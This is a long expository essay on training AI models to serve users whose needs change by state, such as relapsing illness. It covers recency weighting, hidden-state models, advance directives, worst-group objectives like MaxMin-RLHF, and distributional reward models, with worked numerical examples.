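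Even when a preference has changed for good, recent material isn't always the best guide to it. *HorizonBench* tests models on invented users whose preferences change after a life event. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct frameworks but never says so. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the right answer from five options 52.1% of the time when given six months of conversation, and 42.8% when given only the ten most recent turns. According to Li and colleagues, selecting turns doesn't help because the history only implies the new preference, and even the conversation about the life event never names it.

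### How quickly systems catch up

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this ability to infer a reward. The model reads several comparisons and one person's choices in them, then predicts which of two new answers she would choose. In principle, three or four choices she made today could replace the assistant's entire estimate of her preferences from last week.

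Sun and colleagues find that choices alone are not enough for their model. It represents each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, averages these differences with a sign showing which answer won, and multiplies the result by a matrix learned in training. But the average isn't proportional to the strength of a preference. In the simplest case, with one feature, a reward gap of 1 gives an average of 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so a need three times as strong looks about twice as strong. No single matrix can correct this for everyone. Sun and colleagues prove that for some people the error remains even with unlimited examples.

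The paper proves this limit only for a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's reward from enough choices, so the paper goes too far in presenting this as a limit of binary choices in general.

One proposed remedy is to record how long a person takes to choose, since people decide faster when one option is clearly better. Its proponents report large improvements on both synthetic and real data about human decisions. But response time could mislead when someone is ill, because exhaustion slows every choice. Her most urgent preferences might look weak unless the model accounted for how fast she usually chooses in that state.

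Other researchers have measured how systems recover after a simulated change. *COPE* (2026) replaced each simulated user partway through training and kept what the system had learned about the old one. The system's personalisation score dropped slightly and soon recovered. *PEARL*, which becomes less certain only about the features where its predictions have gone wrong, scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount or drop all old data. *PEARL* needed about 2,000 interactions to outperform a system that always picked the answer it currently rated highest.

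A model that learns people's preferences quickly may still be slow to recover when those preferences change. In the simulated market of *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), language models compete for customers, half of whom suddenly swap how much they care about two product features. The best models recovered fully in 10 to 15 rounds, while the worst stayed at least 20% below their earlier level. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had learned the original preferences fastest, but they lost about 19 points on average after the swap. A delay of 10 to 15 rounds is tolerable if a person's needs have changed permanently, but a temporary episode may be over by then.

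### Needs that come back

Discounting old judgements leaves little weight on the woman's last episode, just as the moving average in Tomašev and colleagues' simulation would. Suppose she has an episode in every tenth session, compares A and B once per session and always picks the one worth more to her at the time. Suppose also that each judgement's weight is multiplied by 0.8 every session. Just before an episode is due, her past episodes make up 3% of the total weight, although they make up 10% of her sessions. A's lead over B is then 3.47 points, compared with 2.20 without a discount, so recency weighting makes the reward worse for her just when she is about to need B.

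When episodes are longer, the assistant adjusts late both when they begin and when they end. If an episode lasts five sessions after a long ordinary stretch, A stays ahead for the first four, so she doesn't get a single step until the fifth. After she recovers, B stays ahead for two sessions. A steeper discount shortens the delay, but when episodes last one session, even an assistant that remembers only the previous session always gives her the answer she needed last time.

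Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, measured the same problem in a different setting. Their model learns to classify data, such as emails as spam or genuine, by reading labelled examples, without changing its parameters. They replaced one pattern in the data with another, then brought the first back. Shortly after the first pattern returned, the model was right 17% to 51% of the time if it read only the latest examples, 81% to 88% if it cleared its examples at each change and started again, and at least 99% if it was given stored examples of the returning pattern.

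Under certain conditions, the benefit of recalling old examples is provably the accuracy a system would otherwise lose while relearning. Some patterns took 50 new examples to relearn and others more than 1,000. By this standard, recall should matter a great deal for chat assistants. Users in PRISM made about twenty comparisons each, so most would never supply enough to relearn even an easy pattern during an episode.

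The stored examples have to come from the right period. When Wu and colleagues shifted the boundaries of their stored segments by 200 examples, so that each segment mixed two patterns, a gain of 3.09 points over starting again became a loss of 3.67. An assistant that stores the last good days before a relapse together with the relapse itself could do similar damage. Their method also has to see how well each set of examples performs on recent data before it can choose one, so it may recognise a short episode only after it ends. (*Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) gives a nearly optimal algorithm for exploiting recurrence in theory, and is also concerned with bias that accumulates when a system reuses old data repeatedly.)

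*SPRInG* (2026) includes a test of how language models handle returning preferences. The researchers trained a writing assistant on one person's data for two periods, switched to another person's for the next two, and then returned to the first. The assistant wrote about as well for the first person as it would have without the interruption. This is encouraging, but the test could reveal little forgetting because personalisation added little to the scores. In the last period, a model with no personalisation scored 0.298 on overlap with the person's own words, and one of the personalised methods used for comparison scored 0.320.

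A first episode is harder still, because the assistant has no earlier one to recall. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) finds that 77% of the sustained interests in its users' histories keep recurring and 13% fade. It describes sudden bursts as ambiguous, since they may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest. An assistant can't tell from one burst of requests for very small steps whether the woman's needs have changed permanently.

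### A reward for each recurring state

For needs that come in episodes, a better design uses a small set of recurring states, each with its own reward, and keeps a running estimate of which state the person is in. A hidden Markov model can produce that estimate. It assumes that an unseen state persists or switches with fixed probabilities and affects what the system can observe.

Researchers have built the parts of this design separately. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) simulates an economy that alternates between inflation and recession, which changes the reward for calling or emailing a customer. *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (2026) fits a hidden Markov model with five states to daily records of what people view and do. It measures each user against her own recent baseline, which suits episodic needs because a short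 message means little from someone who always writes short ones. The system in *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (2026) learns when to start a conversation uninvited, and stores users' feedback by time and activity instead of in one overall profile. None of these systems deals with a relapsing illness or weeks without money.

Suppose the woman's message is unusually short for her in 80% of episodes and in 20% of ordinary weeks. After a short message, the probability of an episode is

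$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%,$$

and after a message of normal length it is 2.7%. B is the better answer whenever this probability exceeds 4.8%. The assistant should therefore give a single step after a short message and a full plan otherwise, which raises her mean utility from 0.595 to 0.611.

But a system that has learned only which answer wins in each state can't get this result. With a 31% chance of an episode, an ordinary week is still more likely, so the system would pick A, and her mean utility would be 0.54. A ranking of the answers in each state is enough if the assistant knows her state for certain, but if it is unsure, it also needs to know how much better one answer is than the other. Learning a reward for each state therefore doesn't solve the original problem that comparisons reveal little about how strong a need is.

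If the assistant always asked whether this was a bad week and she always answered accurately, her mean utility would be 0.64, minus the nuisance of being asked. Asking would be better for her than relying on message length if each question lowered her utility by less than 0.029. Answering would also demand less of her than raising the subject herself, although a question about her health may still be unwelcome.

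Some evidence suggests that a direct answer would help current models. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations relevant to a changed preference. GPT-6 Astra chose the right answer 27% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively. These are large gains for one sentence, though GPT-6 Astra would still have been wrong about half the time.

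The assistant also has to stop using a person's answer when it no longer applies. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a memory which stores only what a user said can't separate an instruction for one occasion from a standing preference. If she asks for one step during a relapse, the assistant could keep giving her only one step in good weeks. *PairPref* (2026) gave eight models the same request in two situations, one where a stored preference should guide the answer and one where it should not. When the models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs.

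### Which judgement should count

In the planning example, the woman would want a single step during an episode whether you asked her then or beforehand. But suppose that in an ordinary week she tells the assistant, "When I'm ill, don't let me cancel my appointments," and then during an episode she asks it to cancel all of them. Even perfect knowledge of her state wouldn't settle which request the assistant should follow.

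Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person might have. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. They compare eight objectives for an assistant in this situation, several of which correspond to old positions in philosophy and medical ethics.

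One position is that the present self should decide, because she has to live through the moment. Real-time reward applies this idea. Medical law in many countries comes close to it, since an adult who can make a decision may refuse treatment for reasons others consider foolish, and illness alone doesn't remove that right. Rebecca Dresser defended a related view in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), that an earlier self's wishes should not override the current patient's interests.

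One objection to this view is that an episode can distort a person's judgement as well as change their needs. Someone who is severely depressed may cancel an appointment because she is sure nothing will help, and regret it within a week. Real-time reward also gives the assistant an incentive to encourage whichever state makes the person easiest to please.

Another position is that the reward should follow what a person wants on reflection. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and Frankfurt thought the second desire was more truly the addict's own. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, a developer who takes this position picks one privileged reward function and judges everything by it.

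Somebody then has to choose that function. The woman's judgement in ordinary weeks may be a poor basis for it, because being well doesn't make her a good judge of being ill. The economist George Loewenstein has described "empathy gaps", in which people who are calm or comfortable misjudge what they will want when they are in pain or afraid. While she is well, the woman may set rules for her bad weeks that she can't follow.

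Carroll and colleagues show that even a well-chosen reward function can harm the person it belongs to. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that acts on this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, and he is miserable from then on.

Instructions made in advance let the person choose which of her judgements should count. The classic case is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the story a standard model of how people bind their future selves, and ethicists call such arrangements Ulysses contracts.

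Psychiatry has a practical version of this problem. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well writes down which treatments she accepts or refuses if a later episode leaves her unable to decide. A self-binding directive also asks clinicians to treat her even if she objects at the time. When Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder in Britain, about four in five of those who answered a question on self-binding directives endorsed them. Most of these supporters said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. They have experienced both states and favour the judgement they make while well, though people who distrust such directives may have been less likely to answer.

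Ronald Dworkin defended advance instructions in *Life's Dominion* (1993), the book to which Dresser was replying. He argued that respecting a person means respecting her view of her life as a whole, even after she has lost that view to dementia. Their dispute is so difficult partly because people with dementia never return to their earlier selves. A woman with a relapsing illness recovers between episodes, so she can see how her instructions worked and revise them before the next one. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee. This is a reason to distrust instructions from someone who has never had an episode, but a much weaker reason once she has had five.

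But her approval afterwards can't settle everything. Carroll and colleagues call judging a whole history by the person's last reward function "final reward", and warn that it leaves a system free to influence her, for example by talking her into approving. They also worry that a system could do the opposite, fixing on her early preferences and keeping her from changing her mind. Reviewing her instruction after each episode would reduce this second danger, but only if the assistant doesn't steer the review.

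An assistant also can't reliably tell when an instruction applies. In psychiatry, a clinician usually assesses whether the person can still make the decision, but our assistant can judge only by the length of a message. If it treated every short message as a sign of an episode, it would be wrong 69% of the time, overruling a woman who was well.

This makes a strong case for advance instructions that set a default but leave the present self free to change it. She could ask the assistant to offer one step first whenever her message is short, and to give the full plan if she asks for it. If the default is wrong, she only has to send one more message. Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective allows only policies that are at least as good as having no assistant under every one of her reward functions. They admit that this may rule out everything except doing nothing. A default like this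 one could well pass that test for a weekly plan. It is too weak for the cancelled appointments, because the woman asked the assistant to hold firm precisely when she tells it not to. Binding instructions of that kind need a much more reliable way to recognise an episode, and probably someone she has chosen to confirm it.

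## The view that the worst-served state should be protected

When an assistant can't tell which state a person is in, it can still choose an answer that works tolerably well in all of them. Some researchers think training should aim for this by using a worst-group objective, which maximises results for the worst-served group instead of the average result. For one person with varying states, this means each answer is scored by its value in the state where it does worst.

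In the planning example, the full plan (A) is worth 0 at worst, during an episode, and the single step (B) is worth 0.55 at worst, in an ordinary week. The worst-state rule therefore leads to B, which gives the woman 0.05 less than A on each ordinary occasion and 1 more in each episode. B also has the higher mean utility, so averaging leads to the same choice here. If episodes are rare enough, for example 1% of occasions, A has the higher mean, but the worst-state rule still leads to B however rare they are.

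### Rare groups in machine learning

The idea comes from research on models that work well overall and badly for a minority, such as speech recognisers that often mishear people with less common accents. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how repeated training can widen such a gap. Badly served users leave, so they supply less of the data for the next round, and the retrained model serves the remaining ones worse. In symbols, a group with $\lambda_k$ users and an average loss of $R_k$ has

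$$\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

users in the next round, where $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. In one simulation two groups started with equal numbers and equal accuracy. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, the model began to favour the other, and over several hundred rounds the smaller group almost vanished from the data.

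Someone with episodic needs may stop using the assistant only while she is ill. Suppose each useless plan halves the chance that the woman turns to the assistant in her next episode. Episodes then fall from 10% of her data to 5.3% after one such plan and 2.7% after two, and the second figure is below the 4.8% at which B stops being the better single answer. The usual figures on how many users stay would barely show the problem, because she comes back every time she recovers.

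Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy needs no record of who belongs to which group. It limits the loss of every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, using the bound

$$R_k \le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta, \qquad C = \sqrt{2(1/\alpha-1)^2+1}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which it exceeds a threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. Training therefore ignores small errors and concentrates on large ones, regardless of whose examples produce them. The developer must choose $\alpha$. The guarantee loosens quickly as groups get rarer, with $C$ rising from about 13 for a share of 10% to about 140 for a share of 1%.

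The researchers tested this on autocomplete systems, with 1,000 online workers who retyped tweets in African-American or Standard American English. They then used the workers' answers to simulate repeated rounds. For African-American English, the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%, with slight losses for the majority dialect.

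If developers do know the groups, they can use a simpler objective called group distributionally robust optimisation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x,y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The method needs group labels in training but not in use, which is attractive for states, because raters could report how they were feeling without users ever having to.

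Minimizing the worst-served group's loss did not, on its own, help large neural networks. In one test, models learned to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs, and blond men made up fewer than 1% of the training photos. Ordinary training got 94.8% of new photos right but only 41.1% in the worst-served group, and training with the worst-group objective gave the same 41.1%. Both models had fitted the training photos almost perfectly, so every group had little loss left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues combined the objective with early stopping, accuracy in the worst-served group rose to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell to 91.8%.

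A loss of three points of average accuracy is small, but a photograph shows the hair colour, so one model can be right about every group. The woman's request reads the same whether or not she has relapsed. If she mentioned her relapse, worst-group training could help the model learn from a few such examples with a similarly small loss of average accuracy. If she doesn't mention it, any improvement in the responses she gets during episodes has to make the responses in her ordinary weeks worse.

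### Worst-group objectives in preference training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the idea into preference training. They fit a reward $r_u$ to each group $u$ and look for the policy that maximises

$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The algorithm learns the groups from the data. It assigns each person to the reward model that best fits all of that person's choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and raising that group's reward.

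The paper reports average gains of over 16% in win rate, and of over 33% for minority groups, without harm to the majority. These gains are relative to ordinary RLHF, and they match the results on the best of three datasets. On that dataset, MaxMin's answers beat the starting model's 60% of the time by the minority's standards and 58.75% of the time on average. The figures for ordinary RLHF, trained on ten majority users for each minority user, were 45.1% and 50.1%. On the other two datasets, the gains were 22% and 23% for the minority, and 11% and 12% on average. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users behind the MaxMin models as evenly split between the groups. Compared with ordinary RLHF on evenly split data, the gains on the best dataset shrink to 15% for the minority and 9% on average. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results on only 50 prompts, so the exact figures deserve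 little weight.

The majority may have lost nothing because its wishes were compatible with the minority's. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin produced short positive reviews, which suited both groups. But a reply can't give only a single step and also give a full plan, though a single step followed by the plan may come close.

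MaxMin has difficulty protecting a state that is rare. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that it served two groups roughly equally only when the minority was at least about 20%. MaxMin fits each group's reward to that group's data alone, and the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. A state that supplies 1% of the comparisons therefore has about ten times the error that all the data together would give. Their alternative learns shared features from everyone's data and only a few weights for each group. With a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score on the film-review task from 0.590 to 0.687; perfect knowledge of the rewards would have given 0.808. On mathematics problems, it did much better than MaxMin for minorities of 10% or less, and slightly worse at 15% and 20%.

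Sharing features seems sensible for states, since a woman in a relapse still wants correct information and a civil tone, and only a few of her preferences change. Her episodes, at 10% of occasions or perhaps 2% of judgements, fall in the range where separate reward models do worst. (In a small simulation with 60 artificial raters, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, by fitting separate rewards to clusters.)

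Other methods protect the group whose choices the model predicts worst. Brodkey and colleagues describe one from 2024, by Ramesh and colleagues, that gives the model a group label and minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. If the label is missing when the model is in use, this kind of objective can't favour either answer in the planning example. Let $d$ be A's lead over B, and let A win a share $p$ of comparisons in ordinary weeks and $q$ in episodes, with $p > \tfrac12 > q$. Then

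$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{episode}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = (p-q)\,d.$$

The loss is larger for episodes whenever A leads and larger for ordinary weeks whenever B leads, so the larger of the two losses is smallest at $d=0$. The trained model then produces A and B in the same proportion as the starting model. If that proportion was even, the woman gets a usable answer in half of her episodes, compared with almost none under ordinary pooling. But the outcome would be the same if B were only slightly better in an episode, because the objective depends on which answer wins in each state, not on how much is at stake.

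### Choosing by the low end of a spread

A developer can also protect rare states without naming them. Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for hidden context, estimates a spread of possible scores for each answer. In one version the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ the loss is

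$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. More data doesn't make the spread disappear, because it represents disagreement between contexts, which remains however many judgements the developer collects.

A developer could use the spread to learn that something unrecorded affects the judgements, even without knowing what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained, using their mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the first version of the model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture.

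The spread of scores also lets a developer choose cautiously, by ranking answers by a low quantile instead of the mean. This could be the score that an answer falls below only 1% of the time. One test prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean score than the refusal because it was more helpful, but its scores were also more spread out, so the refusal ranked higher by the low quantile.

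| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution nearly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary model, but lowered helpfulness by two points. It did so without any record of which instruction a rater had received. However, both contexts were common here, and the cautious answer happened to be the one the researchers wanted. Caution could also favor a bland answer with a narrow spread that is of little use to a person in a relapse.

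In the planning example, comparing only A and B doesn't show which answer is risky. A 90% win rate for A fixes only the fraction inside $\Phi$, at about 1.28, and the spread could belong to either answer. If raters also compare both with the nine other replies from the earlier example, which never beat B and beat A only in episodes, the data can show the categorical version that A has a low tail. A 1% quantile then favours B. The quantile also determines how rare a state can be and still affect the result. A 5% quantile would miss the woman's episodes if they supplied 2.2% of her judgements.

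### When protection costs too much

Now suppose that A is worth 0.9 in ordinary weeks and B only 0.3, while in an episode A is worth 0.2 and B 0.4. Episodes still make up 10% of occasions. The worst-state rule picks B again, because its lowest value is 0.3 and A's is 0.2. Yet A's mean utility is 0.83 and B's is 0.31. With B, the woman would give up 0.6 in each of nine ordinary weeks to gain 0.2 in one episode, and it is hard to imagine her agreeing to that.

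The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight that might crash, so a rule that considers only the worst outcome forbids taking it. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that such objections also apply to their method and leave the dispute open.

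The objection has more force for states than for groups. The majority's good service does not compensate a minority that is served badly, but the woman herself benefits from the ordinary weeks that make up for her bad ones. If the scale measured everything that matters to her, she would have good reason to prefer the higher average. But good weeks can't make up for some losses. If she misses the deadline for a benefit claim during a relapse, she can lose months of income, and someone with no money this week can't buy food with next week's wages. In such cases, the value given to the answer that week understates what is at stake, and a developer could either correct the values or give the bad state extra weight.

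Taken literally, the worst-state rule can harm the state it was meant to protect. In the original planning example, B is worth 1 in an episode and 0.55 in an ordinary week, so if the assistant always gives B, the ordinary week is the worst-served state. If the assistant may vary its answers at random, it must give A three times in seven to satisfy the rule, which brings both states to 0.571. The woman then gets a useless plan in 43% of her episodes to improve her ordinary weeks by 0.02. MaxMin-RLHF could behave like this, since each training step helps whichever group has the lowest reward at the time.

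A better rule compares each state with the best that any answer could do for it. Brodkey and colleagues use a similar standard for groups, but they take a ratio, while the table below uses a difference. They point out that minimising the largest loss can leave every other group far from its own best. They also describe an alternative from a 2026 paper by Latham and Moharrami, which is to maximise the average while guaranteeing each protected group a minimum level of welfare.

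| Rule | Original example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | B (0.595 against 0.54) | A (0.83 against 0.31) |
| Highest worst value | B (0.55 against 0) | B (0.3 against 0.2) |
| Smallest worst shortfall | B (0.05 against 1) | A (0.2 against 0.6) |
| Highest mean with at least 0.2 in each state | B | A |

The shortfall rule also avoids Shirali and colleagues' objection that comparisons can't determine the level of rewards in each state. A shortfall is a difference within one state, so any constant added to that state's values cancels. But the developer still has to know how large the differences are, and the rule doesn't account for how often each state occurs. If A were better by 0.3 on 99% of occasions and B were better by 0.4 on the remaining 1%, the rule would select B, and the mean would be 0.29 lower than with A.

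The minimum-level rule takes better account of how often each state occurs, because it follows the average unless some state falls below the minimum. Its result depends on the minimum the developer sets. If the minimum were 0.3 instead of 0.2, A would no longer qualify in the second example, and the rule would pick B.

### Finding and choosing the states

A practical objection to all these rules is that preference data seldom records a rater's state, so nobody can tell which judgements to protect. Methods that need no labels partly answer this. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes one that starts with many random candidate reward functions and puts the recorded choices in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first choice, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any choice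 that no remaining candidate fits. Each new shuffle can select a different candidate. The method then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and repeats the process. When the woman's choices conflict, some selected candidates fit her ordinary weeks and others fit her episodes.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also criticise distributional preference learning for treating each answer's spread of scores separately. If two successive answers each fail 10% of people, the spreads don't show whether both fail the same 10%. This matters for someone in a long episode, who could get bad replies for a fortnight rather than just once.

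Without labels, though, an urgent need is hard to tell from an error. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that a method which concentrates on large losses has trouble distinguishing a minority from outliers or deliberate sabotage. In the planning example, if the woman's choices have a reliability of $\beta = 5$, she picks B in 44% of ordinary comparisons, where little is at stake, and only about one in five of her judgements for B comes from an episode. Asking raters how they are, even with a single optional question, would probably help more than any of these algorithms.

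Another objection is that one person moves between groups. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm puts each person wholly in one cluster, so a woman who prefers A 90% of the time is grouped with people who prefer full plans, and nothing protects her during her episodes. This is a fault of the clustering and not of the worst-group objective, since a developer could sort conversations instead of people. Brodkey and colleagues' overlapping groups could also include one for people with a relapsing illness and another for people now in a relapse, if the system can detect which groups apply. For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons their method needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. If the smallest group is a state that makes up 1% of occasions, the method needs ten times as much data as it would if that state made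 up 10%.

The hardest objection is that someone has to decide which states count, and a worst-case rule makes that decision unusually powerful. Adding one state in which neither answer helps gives A and B the same worst value, 0, so the rule can no longer choose between them. The shortfall rule is unaffected, because neither answer falls short of the best available in that state. A worst-case rule also doesn't protect a state that nobody lists, and if raters or users can falsely claim to be in a state, they gain influence over everyone's assistant. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Even in the coffee experiment, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data.

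Developers who average preferences make a similar decision about which states count, because the mix of raters determines how much weight each state gets. A worst-case rule at least requires developers to list the states they consider, and people who live with those states could help write the list.

### Fixed rules for crises

For the most serious states, a developer can write a rule instead of training for the worst case. The rule might require an assistant to give a crisis line's number when someone mentions suicide, or to offer a single step when a user says she is unwell. The developer doesn't have to estimate utilities to write the rule, and it works however rare the state is. The developer can also correct it without collecting new judgements.

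Suppose the assistant gives A by default and B whenever the woman mentions an episode, and she mentions half of them. In the original example, this fixed rule serves her almost as well on average as always giving B, but the answers she gets during the episodes she doesn't mention are still worth nothing. In the second example, the fixed rule gives her 0.84, compared with 0.31 for the worst-state rule. A worst-case objective makes her answers worse in ordinary weeks to protect her during episodes, whereas a fixed rule leaves those answers unchanged.

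Fixed rules fail in other ways. They may give a helpline number to a novelist asking about a character's overdose but not to a person who hints that she is in trouble. Someone also has to specify the right response, and psychiatrists disagree about which answers are safe. Few developers will write a rule for someone who has gone a week without wages or is on the third day of a migraine, and there are too many such states to list. A trained objective can extend to descriptions that nobody foresaw if the training data contains something similar.

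A developer can combine the two approaches by setting fixed rules for a short list of emergencies and a minimum level of service for milder states that the model can recognise from the conversation. The minimum requires measuring results separately for each state, which is worth doing under any training objective because an overall average can hide failures in rare states.

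## How much needs vary within one person, and whether models respond

Following or protecting a person's rare states is worthwhile only if her needs really differ between occasions. Direct measurements of this are hard to find, but psychologists have measured how much people's behaviour varies, and recent studies have measured how often raters contradict themselves. In both, it's hard to tell whether the person changed or the measurement was poor.

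### Variation between people and within them

Suppose researchers measure something, such as anxiety, in many people on several occasions each. They can write the result for person $p$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{p,t} = \tau_p + s_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t},$$

where $\tau_p$ is the person's stable level, $s_{p,t}$ is how far her state takes her from it that day, and $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is measurement error. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all the variance that comes from stable differences between people:

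$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)+\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

An ICC of 1 would mean that each person gets the same result every time, and an ICC of 0 would mean that people don't differ in their stable levels. The within-person share is $1-\text{ICC}$, which includes measurement error unless researchers estimate that separately.

In the planning example, the single step (B) is worth 0.05 less than the full plan (A) in an ordinary week and 1 more in an episode. If we measure this gap (B minus A), the ICC is 0 because all the users are alike, and the whole variance of about 0.099 lies within people. But a person whose gap alternated weekly between 0.37 and −0.26 would have the same mean and variance without any rare state. A large within-person share of the variance therefore doesn't show that people have rare, urgent needs. Such needs can also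 exist when the share is small, because a state that takes up only 1% of occasions adds little to the variance.

### Traits as distributions of states

Psychologists long argued about whether personality or the situation does more to determine how people behave. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, Fleeson (2001) found a way to reconcile the two sides. In three studies, people repeatedly reported how they were behaving over two to three weeks of everyday life. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every major personality trait, yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable. On this view a trait is a distribution of states, so an outgoing person is often quiet, but less often than a shy person.

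How much a person varied was also stable. For extraversion, it partly reflected how strongly she reacted to situations that invite outgoing behaviour. An assistant could therefore learn that a user varies a lot as well as what she is usually like, which supports the idea of a profile that records how needs vary. But two or three weeks of ordinary life would include few relapses, and how outgoing someone is on a given day is weak evidence of what would help her.

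Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, asked whether findings about a group apply to its members. Such findings do apply if the process is ergodic, which means roughly that one person followed over time looks statistically like many people observed once. Fisher and colleagues analyzed six sets of repeated measurements, each with about 90 participants, and found that the variance around the average was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups.

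Relationships between measurements could differ too. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an example from these data. People who felt more fear than others also avoided more. But some individuals showed no such link in their own data, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

The same thing could happen in preference data. People with a chronic illness may want more detailed plans than healthy people because they have more to organise. But each of them may want less detail on a worse day. A reward model that had learned only the pattern across people would favour a more detailed plan for a woman who says her illness is bad this week.

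### What three Reddit posts can show

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the variation in online writing comes from differences between people and how much from changes in a person's state. They collected 5,001 Reddit posts from 2006 to 2016, three from each of 1,667 people, with each person's posts drawn from different subreddits (Reddit's topic forums).

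They used one tool to count words with known emotional and social associations in each post, and another, based on the 2024 language model GPT-4o, to pick out psychologically revealing passages. GPT-4o then filled in questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk as if it had written the post, once from the word counts and once from the passages. This gave two sets of scores on 26 scales. They calculated that 72–74% of the variance was within people and 26–28% between them, and conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences do. They also sorted the posts into six psychological types, and only 5.3% of people had all three posts in the same type.

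These results are close to what pure chance would produce. Suppose that posts by one person were no more alike than posts by strangers. The averages of three posts would still differ from person to person by luck, with a third of the variance of single posts. A calculation that treats this luck as a stable difference puts the between-person share at

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1} = 25\%.$$

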